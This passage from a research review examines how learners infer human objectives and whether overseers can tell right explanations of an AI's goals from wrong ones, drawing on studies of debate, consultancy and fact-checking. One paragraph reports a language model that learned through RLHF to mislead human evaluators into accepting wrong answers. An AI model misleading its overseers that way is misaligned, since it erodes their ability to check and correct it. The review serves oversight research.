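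The other reading assumes that the commander is trying to teach. For each possible set of answers m, the scouts work out the weights θ_m that a literal reading would give them. They then assume that the commander prefers answers that bring θ_m close to the true priorities θ\*:

P(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ_m − θ\*‖²).

The scouts don't know θ\*, so they use the result of the literal reading in its place. They then take a further step in the direction that distinguishes the commander's answer from the alternatives.

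In a simplified example with one scout and two goals, the scout gives time and devices a weight of 0.5 each. It proposes a path that saves time but skips a suspicious device, and the commander accepts. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.2, a scout that reads the acceptance literally raises the weight on time to 0.6. A rejection would have lowered it to 0.4, and a helpful teacher who cared mostly about devices would have rejected the path. A scout that takes this into account raises the weight on time further, to 0.76.

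This lets the scouts learn from few answers, but is justified only if people answer with the scouts' learning in mind. All the scouts in the experiment used both readings, so the results do not show how much the second reading contributed.

Participants received different amounts of explanation. One group saw only the proposed paths. A second group also read a short reason for each proposal, for example that the path was among the best 1% for saving time. A third group received a fuller explanation that included the drawbacks, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing.

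Yuan and colleagues measured the scouts' learning with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| | Plans only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
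|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Approximate share of pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned more when people saw explanations, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. Because the learning method was the same in every group, the improvement must have come from people giving better answers. The explanations seem to have helped them see the priorities behind a plan and decide whether to reject it.

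Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in how much the scouts learned, although people given full explanations played for almost ten minutes longer. But they understood the scouts better. When Yuan and colleagues asked participants to estimate the scouts' current priorities, the full-explanation group was more accurate than both other groups from halfway through the game. The estimates of the group that saw only plans did not improve during the game.

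Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the extra understanding did not improve people's feedback. People may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use it, or the answers may have been too limited to express it. Three yes-or-no answers allow only eight combinations per round, and a rough idea of the scouts' priorities was often enough to find the best one. If the second reason is right, better explanations will not help a learner much unless people can also give more detailed answers.

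Explanations had no significant effect on people's trust in the scouts. The scouts always reached their destination in the end, which may have made people trust them anyway.

Two features of the study make its results less certain. The priorities stayed on the screen throughout the game, so participants only had to apply them. People who must work out what they want may answer less consistently. Yuan and colleagues also removed 13 people as outliers based on their alignment results, the outcome the study measured. Four were from the group that saw only plans, two from the brief-explanation group and seven from the full-explanation group, so the removals could have affected the comparison between groups.

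The study provides only indirect evidence for REVEALE because nobody approved or rejected an explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations, but the scouts used these ratings only to choose the form of later explanations, not to estimate priorities.

The plans also gave people information about the scouts. Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the plans they currently thought best, because more informative proposals might have made the scouts look unreliable. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) suggests that a robot can show people what it has learned without learning much more slowly. Fifty online participants correctly identified what a robot did and did not know from its questions alone. When a robot chose questions that also revealed what it had learned, it learned as quickly as one that aimed only to learn.

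### New demonstrations for a named feature

Merker and colleagues start with a robot that has learned from human demonstrations to carry a mug of coffee. Suppose people kept the mug upright every time but carried it past a laptop at very different distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it asks.

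To decide what to ask about, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Because some features naturally vary more than others, it compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not attend to that feature. After a language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, the robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each possible set of neglected features. It then names the most probable set and asks for new demonstrations that focus on those features.

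The robot also interprets the old and new demonstrations differently. It models the probability of a trajectory τ as

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where θ₁ is the weight of feature 1 in the reward and β₁ is the attention the demonstrator paid to it. If β₁ is zero, the demonstration provides no information about θ₁. For the original demonstrations, the robot assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others. For the new ones, it does the reverse. This keeps a demonstrator's carelessness about the mug, while concentrating on the laptop, from counting as evidence that the mug doesn't matter.

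Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for a demonstration without further guidance, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed starting set, trained a reward function, and measured the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest.

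| What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The scale runs from the worst test trajectory to the best, so the gain was only about 2% of the range. Still, naming the feature was the only condition in which new demonstrations improved the reward function on average.

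Most of this benefit depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, the result for the named feature fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

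The explanation therefore helped mainly by determining how the robot should interpret the new demonstrations. The weighting is based on the assumption that people concentrated on one particular feature, and the robot has good reason to assume this only if it asked them to. Participants did report concentrating on the named feature. After watching the robot move, by contrast, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

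Naming a feature did not always make the request clear. After hearing that the robot was unsure about its distance from the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. Compared with unguided demonstrations, the average distance hardly changed, but the differences between people more than doubled. A REVEALE explanation would at least have shown the weight the robot gave to distance, and people could have said whether it was too high or too low.

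The study also assumed that the robot had found the right feature. The researchers always named a feature that the starting demonstrations had neglected, so the results from human participants do not reflect mistakes the robot might make in detecting it. If the robot named the wrong feature, the weighting could lead it to discount useful demonstrations.

People did not find the task significantly easier when the robot named a feature. Five preferred this condition, five preferred to see the robot move and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the robot move said it gave them a specific path to correct. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced new demonstrations with choices between trajectories, accompanied by explanations of what the robot was unsure about.

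### Responding to a model's account of one's preferences

Blair and colleagues let people discuss a model's explanation of their judgements. In one study, 21 participants judged whether an agent in an apple-farming game behaved respectfully. In another, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Participants first commented on a few examples. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features may have influenced their judgements and named others they might consider. Participants explained in their own words why each feature did or did not matter to them.

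A language model then used the whole conversation to predict each person's judgements of 50 further scenarios. Its accuracy was 9–12% better than that of a similar system without the discussion. This supports the idea that people can usefully correct a model's account of their reasons, but it does not isolate the effect of the corrections, because the discussion also gave the model more text to work with. Participants also judged the 50 scenarios after the discussion, so some may have adopted features that the model had suggested. Blair and colleagues might not consider this a flaw, since they meant the discussion to help people form their preferences. But if an overseer already has a definite objective, an explanation that changes it would be a problem.

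Wojtowicz and colleagues came closest to testing approvals directly. They asked people to make 20 choices, either between two responses to a moral dilemma or between two films. A language model had already identified ten dimensions that might matter in each domain, such as privacy for dilemmas and humour for films. After each choice, one group saw three statements about what the choice suggested, such as that they prioritize moral integrity, and could approve or remove each one. Another group could adjust each statement's strength on a five-level scale, for example from wanting to skip action films to loving them.

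The learner represents a person's preferences as a list of ten weights, θ. It averages the feedback on each dimension to get a second list, θ̄, in which an approved statement contributes its stated value and a removed one contributes zero. If a statement with a value of 0.8 appeared four times and the person approved it three times, the average would be 0.6, before a final rescaling. The learner then chooses θ to minimize

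prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The middle term keeps the weights small, and μ determines how strongly the feedback pulls them towards θ̄. A mistaken approval therefore only shifts a weight, whereas REVEALE's strict rule would fix the weight permanently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how well the learner predicted choices it had not been trained on, with and without the feedback. They also asked people which of the two resulting preference profiles described them better, on a scale where positive numbers meant they preferred the profile learned with feedback.

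| Domain and type of feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average preference for the profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, approve or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, approve or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Approvals improved predictions for moral dilemmas (146 participants) but not for films (151 participants). The result for dilemmas is the most direct evidence here that a learner can benefit when real people approve or reject its inferences. Removing a statement pulls the weight towards zero, even if the person thought the opposite was true or the statement was too weak. Choosing a level lets people make those corrections, which may be why it helped with films, though it helped less than approvals did with dilemmas.

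People preferred the film profiles that included their approvals, although the approvals had not made the learner's predictions more accurate. The comparison is inexact because the researchers calculated the accuracy figures with settings chosen after the experiment, while participants judged profiles computed with the settings used during it. Even so, an overseer's satisfaction with a corrected objective is weak evidence that the correction worked.

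Feedback helped most when the learner had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. Well-chosen features can also help a learner before anyone approves an explanation. In a separate group that gave no feedback on statements, using the ten dimensions instead of ten random directions in the model's data raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Each approved statement described only what a single choice suggested, whereas REVEALE's explanations describe the reward function the learner has inferred from all its data. The test choices also came from the same collection of dilemmas or films as the training choices, so the experiment didn't test the learner on a new kind of situation, like meeting a lone dog for the first time.

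## Can people tell a right explanation from a wrong one?

The simulated overseers in REVEALE's experiments never misjudged an explanation. A real overseer has to infer the learner's priorities from the explanation, and then notice where those priorities differ from their own. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately. Some have measured how well people infer an agent's priorities, and others have measured how often people accept false explanations.

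### Reading an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how well people could identify the priorities of agents that had learned to drive on a highway or play Pac-Man. The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. One got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. After screening, 127 people judged the driving agents and 159 judged the Pac-Man agents. For each pair of priorities, they said which one the agent gave more weight to, or that it weighted both equally.

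Every participant saw a few situations from the agent's experience. Some groups watched short videos of them, while others saw still images with reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits the agent's expected future reward into one bar per priority. Septon and colleagues picked the situations either at random, which favours common ones, or by how much the agent's next action mattered.

In both games, people who saw the bars identified priorities significantly more accurately than people who watched videos. But they still struggled when two priorities were close together, as the table shows for one agent from each game.

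| What people saw | Correct answers, fast-driving agent | Correct answers, ghost-eating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of common situations | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of important situations | 26% | 30% |
| Common situations with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important situations with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

Every group did worse than guessing on the ghost-eating agent, since a guess among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. The bars may partly explain this. They show the total reward an agent expects, which depends on its opportunities as well as its priorities. A Pac-Man maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts, so this agent's bars for the two were nearly equal, although its training had weighted ghosts a hundred times as heavily. A REVEALE gradient avoids this by showing the weights directly.

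In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) used similar driving agents and added a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one type of explanation, and each of the 49 people in the second saw all three types that explained individual decisions.

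| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| Video of the alternative outcome | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcome and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination helped most with an agent that strongly preferred the right-hand lane. Reaching that lane requires changing lanes, so someone who only watches the car can easily think the agent's priority is changing lanes, much as dogs and pedestrians were easy to confuse in the driving data. People didn't notice the improvement. They were about equally confident with every explanation, and 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last.

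Sanneman and Shah compared a wider range of methods in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, which favours REVEALE's lists of weights. But complete or nearly complete information also increased workload. When there were many features, grouping them into broader concepts reduced workload and helped people understand the reward function more than any other method except direct information.

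Such groupings have to match the reward. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed 51 people simplified maps of the rewards in a five-by-five grid. Some maps merged squares with similar rewards, and others merged squares that had little in common. The researchers then measured understanding in two ways. People ranked features by importance, and their score was the number of pairwise orderings they shared with the true ranking, divided by the number of different orderings in the two rankings combined. With three features, someone who gets two of the three pairs right scores 2/4, or 0.5. People also drew the best route they could find, which earned

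score = 1 − (R_best − R_drawn) / (R_best − R_worst),

where each R is the true reward of a route.

Both scores fell as the maps became less accurate. The correlation between a map's error and the ranking score was −0.83 for one reward function and −0.97 for the other. For the route score, it was −0.68 and −0.63. In a second experiment, where 47 people collected coloured samples, map errors again lowered the ranking scores but had no significant effect on the route scores. People may therefore find it easier to understand a list of priorities than to work out how the learner would act on it. An overseer might correctly read that the reward function gives dogs no weight, yet not realise that the car could hit one.

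### Accepting false explanations

In all of these studies, the explanations described the agent's rewards, if sometimes crudely, and nobody had to reject one. Fact-checking studies come closer to testing whether people can reject a wrong explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims with one kind of help, such as passages from Wikipedia or an explanation from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table separates the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation was right.

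| Help with the claim | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said the text had looked convincing. Those who recognized that an explanation was wrong had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Current models contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did, so overseers can't rely on contradictions to spot wrong explanations.

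In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured which errors people notice in explanations. GPT-4V wrote sound explanations of moral judgements, each about an image and a short text, and the researchers then introduced one of three kinds of flaw into most of them. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error.

| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
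|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Left out a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |
| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who read a sound explanation (3.12 versus 3.23 on a seven-point scale). People reported errors in 50% of cautiously worded explanations and 41% of confidently worded ones, but confident wording did not raise their trust.

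The low figure for omissions matters for reward learning because the objective R1, which ignores dogs, is wrong by omission. If the learner describes R1 as "I stop for pedestrians", the overseer has to notice that dogs are missing. A full list of weights shows a zero beside the word "dog", which may make the omission easier to catch. Nobody has tested this directly. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered explanations written by six models.

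Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. Both groups made more wrong decisions when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when they worked without one, whether or not the suggestion came with reasons. The tutors resisted suggestions without reasons better than the public did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI's help consisted of written reasoning.

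The effect also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In another, explanations helped people accept correct predictions and recover from incorrect ones. Overall accuracy can hide differences in how people respond to right and wrong outputs, so researchers need to report the two separately.

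False explanations can also be as persuasive as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. But the case against it produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the case for it.

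These models were instructed to persuade, but training on human approval can have a similar effect without such instructions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve. It used reading comprehension and programming tasks whose answers a program could check. After training, human approval rose by more than correctness did, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. In a related result, Shu and colleagues found that explanations trained on people's preferences helped readers less than explanations trained on correct decisions. A learner that writes its own explanations could make them more persuasive in this way, but a REVEALE learner with a fixed formula for its explanations could not.

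### One argument or two

Choosing between two explanations might help the overseer avoid accepting a wrong one, because a rival appears next to it. The closest evidence comes from experiments comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, one AI argues for one of two possible answers to a question, and a judge, who can usually question the AI, decides whether to believe it. Researchers typically assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments before the judge decides. Consultancy therefore resembles approving a single explanation, and debate resembles choosing between two.

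Khan and colleagues (2024) compared consultancy and debate, using language models as experts that could read a text hidden from the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made their verdicts less accurate. In debate, more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that in earlier consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point to that evidence.

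Two newer trials asked human judges for their opinion before and after the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Its human experiments had 507 participants in total, some of whom discussed the debates in groups.

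| Study | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both trials, but consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 trial, consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued against judges' initial mainstream beliefs. Those judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

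The second trial is harder to interpret. The judges in its debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was not far above 50%. When Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related claim instead of the one under debate, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance.

The comparison may also be unfair to consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant who has to defend an assigned answer may argue for something it would never have said otherwise. A fairer test is open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. This is also closer to reward learning, where a learner explains the objective it considers most probable.

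Recchia and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. Each person answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its own answer was correct on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments finished with 73% of answers correct, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger than that of the others. The model alone got 75%. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

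Si and colleagues found the same trade-off. In their study, replacing one explanation with two opposing ones cost people 14 percentage points of accuracy when the single explanation was right and gained them 21 when it was wrong. If w is the share of single explanations that are wrong, the two effects cancel out when

14(1 − w) = 21w,

which gives w = 0.4. Showing both sides is therefore worthwhile when more than 40% of the single explanations would be wrong. If the same held for objectives, a learner should ask for choices early on, when most of its guesses are wrong, and switch to approvals once it is usually right.

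### From debates to objectives

Some of this evidence should carry over to explanations of an objective. If R1's weights appear beside R3's, the entries for dogs differ, and the overseer may notice a zero that they would have skipped in a single list. The overseer is also less tempted to accept whatever the learner proposes, because it proposes two explanations at once.

REVEALE lacks other features of debate. In these experiments one of the two answers was always right, whereas both of a learner's explanations may be wrong. The debaters also criticized each other, while REVEALE's learner shows two lists of scores with no argument against either. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations had no rebuttals either, and with them people reached only 56% on the claims where the single explanation was wrong.

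The overseer also differs from the judges in the debates, who lacked knowledge about the world, such as whether a claim about a vaccine was true. An overseer who checks an objective needs to know what they want. This could make the task easier, since nobody is better placed to say whether dogs matter to them. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as the definition of a correct answer, while a real person may carry out a check incorrectly. An overseer can still misread a minus sign, even though they are the authority on the intended reward.

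### How many approvals are deserved

Even a fairly careful overseer can give mostly undeserved approvals if most of the explanations are wrong. Suppose 20% of the explanations a learner shows are right, and the overseer approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of approvals that go to right explanations is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

Requiring a second approval, with errors independent of the first, raises this share to

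0.2 × 0.9² / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 0.162 / 0.234 ≈ 69%.

The second approval has a cost, because 19% of right explanations now fail to get through, compared with 10% before.

How often an approval is deserved depends heavily on how often the learner is right. If 80% of its explanations were right, a single approval would be deserved 92% of the time. The type of error matters too. If people approved every explanation in which they reported no error, then by Park and colleagues' figures they would approve 84.5% of sound explanations, 31% of those with contradictions and 60.6% of those with omissions. With 20% of explanations right, 41% of approvals would be deserved if all the errors were contradictions, and 26% if they were all omissions.

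A rejection from an overseer who errs in this way also provides more information than an approval. With the original figures, an approval multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, which lowers the probability that the explanation is right from 20% to about 3%. Under REVEALE's strict rule, by contrast, an approval counts as proof, and a rejection without further feedback has almost no effect.

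The learner could ask overseers how sure they are and give more weight to confident answers. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all final judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgements made up 28% of the total. Confidence is less useful for choosing between types of explanation, since it hardly differed from one type to another in Amitai and colleagues' studies.

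### Why the same mistakes recur

The rise from 43% to 69% assumes that the second overseer is no more likely than usual to approve a wrong explanation that the first one approved. This is seldom realistic, because some wrong explanations are more convincing than others. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 explanations are right, and that 160 of the 800 wrong ones fool everybody. The other 640 each have a 12.5% chance of fooling any given overseer. A single overseer still approves 240 of the wrong explanations on average, or 30%, but further approvals are now much weaker evidence that an explanation is right.

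| Approvals required | Right explanations that pass | Wrong ones that pass, independent errors | Deserved approvals | Wrong ones that pass, shared errors | Deserved approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% | 240 | 43% |
| 2 | 162 | 72 | 69% | 170 | 49% |
| 3 | 146 | 22 | 87% | 161 | 47% |

When people share the same errors, requiring a third approval makes the result slightly worse. It removes some right explanations by accident, and almost all of the wrong ones that remain fool everybody.

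Park and colleagues measured how strongly such errors can cluster, though in AI checkers rather than people. They had a model check 50 explanations with omissions, five times each, and it found the omission in 28.4% of the checks. If every check had had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the five would have found the omission in 81% of the explanations, but this happened in only 42%. The model missed most omissions all five times, so repeating the check helped little.

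Votes among people show a weaker sign of the same problem. After the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, individuals were right 61.3% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 67% of the time if their errors were independent, but group votes were right 62.5% of the time. That shortfall is small enough to be chance. Accuracy also did not improve when people discussed the debate and answered again. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

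Overseers share errors because they read the same confident wording, overlook the same missing feature, and often start from the same beliefs. If everyone who checks the car lives in a town where dogs are always on leads, they may all approve R1. Asking the same overseer twice is worse, because whatever they misunderstood the first time will probably mislead them again. In REVEALE, a second test state may show the overseer nothing new, because a linear reward gives the same list of weights at every state.

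A second check is more likely to catch what the first one missed if it is a different kind of check. In both of Amitai and colleagues' studies, people who saw reward bars together with the outcomes of alternative actions did much better than people who saw either alone. Someone who has approved R1's weights could then, for example, watch a simulation of the car meeting a dog with no owner in sight.

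## How many questions are needed, and which ones?

REVEALE reached its best accuracy with 64 choices between explanations for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. If each choice took 30 seconds, an overseer would need 32 minutes for the first and 2 hours and 8 minutes for the second. Having a second person check every answer would double the total working time. But REVEALE draws its alternative explanations at random from the posterior, and Mahmud and colleagues leave the search for better questions to future work.

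### What an answer is worth

A question's expected information gain is the amount by which its answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this measure to decide which robot movements to show people. For a question Q with answer q, it is

gain(Q) = H(R) − E[H(R | q)].

The entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward function, in bits, is H(R) = −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R). It is 0 when the learner is certain and 2 when four reward functions are equally likely. The second term is the average entropy after the answer, weighted by the probability of each possible answer.

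The table applies the formula to the self-driving car, with R1 to R4 equally likely at the start.

| Question | Candidates that imply a yes | Gain without errors | Gain with 10% errors | Gain with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the car stop for a pedestrian with dogs? | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Should it stop for a dog alone? | R3, R4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Should it stop for a plastic bag? | R4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
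| Is R2's explanation right? | R2 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

A correct answer about the lone dog always leaves two candidates, so the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1. An answer about the pedestrian with dogs leaves all four. Asking for approval of R2's explanation has a one-in-four chance of leaving a single candidate, but a no leaves three candidates and 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and errors lower this limit quickly. With a 10% error rate, the limit is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where 0.47 is the entropy of a 10:90 split. With a 20% error rate, it is 0.28 bits. Picking one reward function out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so on average a learner needs at least 10 perfect answers, 19 answers with 10% errors, or 36 with 20% errors. At 30 seconds per answer, that takes 5, 9.5 or 18 minutes. Reducing the overseer's error rate from 20% to 10% therefore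 saves almost half the time.

Each choice in REVEALE probably provided much less than one bit of information. In principle, 64 one-bit answers could determine five weights to about one part in 7,000 each, far more precision than a car needs to decide when to stop.

### Questions that are hard to answer

The same gain can also be written as

gain(Q) = H(q) − E[H(q | R)].

H(q) measures how unsure the learner is about what the overseer will say. The other term measures how unsure the overseer would be, averaged over the reward functions they might have in mind. So a good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the overseer finds obvious.

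Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with volume removal, an older method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidates. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at first. Under volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal even gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, which has zero information gain.

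The difference matters for explanations too. Suppose an overseer makes more mistakes when two explanations are similar, as in the noisy-choice model with α = 5. If R1 and R3 are the only candidates left, a choice between their explanations gives the learner about 0.5 bits of information. If R3 and R4 are left, the choice gives only 0.08 bits because their explanations are so similar, and the learner would do better to ask directly about plastic bags.

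In simulations of four robot and driving tasks, learners that chose questions by information gain needed fewer answers to recover the reward weights than learners that chose them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach two simulated robots and 12 to teach a real one. Each person answered 15 questions from each method per task. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour.

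The learner chooses each question without planning later ones, since planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a sequence chosen this way provides at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it has three times as many questions. The need for an accurate model of the overseer's mistakes is a harder problem. If the model is wrong, the learner may choose questions that are easy according to the model but hard for the overseer.

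### Asking about what the teaching neglected

Information gain also depends on the learner's own beliefs, so a learner that is confidently wrong will overlook the questions it most needs to ask. If a robot is 99% sure that its distance from people doesn't matter, it expects a question about that distance to yield only 0.08 bits. If it thought both answers equally likely, it would expect 1 bit.

Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) addresses this problem. As in their earlier study, the robot works out which features the demonstrations neglected, but then asks people to choose between two trajectories rather than give new demonstrations.

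The robot first sorts its features into three groups, which are those it learned well from the demonstrations, those the demonstrations neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. As before, a language model helps identify the irrelevant ones. Excluding them saves the person's attention. It also reduces computation, because in Merker and colleagues' method the robot compares every possible set of neglected features. Four features allow 16 such sets, while twenty allow more than a million.

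The robot then changes its beliefs about each group before it asks anything. If links between features are left out, its new starting belief about the weights is

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − μᵢ)²),

where μᵢ is its best guess for the weight of feature i and λᵢ is how firmly it holds that guess. The table gives an invented example for a robot that carries coffee.

| Feature | Belief after the demonstrations | Belief before the first question |
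|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (taught well) | About 0.6, held firmly | Unchanged |
| Distance from the person (neglected) | About 0, held firmly | No opinion (λ = 0) |
| Distance from an apple (irrelevant) | About 0.2, by coincidence | About 0 |

The robot's remaining uncertainty is now mostly about the person, so the question with the highest information gain tends to compare two trajectories that pass the person at different distances. The robot can also say that it is unsure about this distance and ask the person to focus on it. It then assumes that the answer depends only on the distance.

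Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove in one task and coffee past a laptop in the other. Each task had four relevant features and four distracting objects, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest. The adjusted beliefs improved this reward over standard information gain by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove task.

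Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features, since adjusting only the irrelevant ones helped less. But when the robot wrongly inferred that the demonstrations had neglected a feature, it also discarded what it had correctly learned about that feature, which left it at a disadvantage until new answers made up for the loss.

In the simulations, when the teacher had neglected a single feature, robots that told people what to focus on improved quickly but later got worse. The answers taught the robots about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on one feature shrinks the others.

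For example, suppose the intended weights are 0.7 for distance from the laptop and 0.7 for distance from the person. After many answers about only the distance from the person, that weight might rise to 0.95. The squares of the weights can't add up to more than 1, so the laptop's weight could be at most 0.31. The robot would move 3 cm closer to the laptop to gain 1 cm of distance from the person, although the owner cares about both distances equally. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so. REVEALE's explanations show all the weights together, so an overseer who compares explanations can also judge the balance between the weights.

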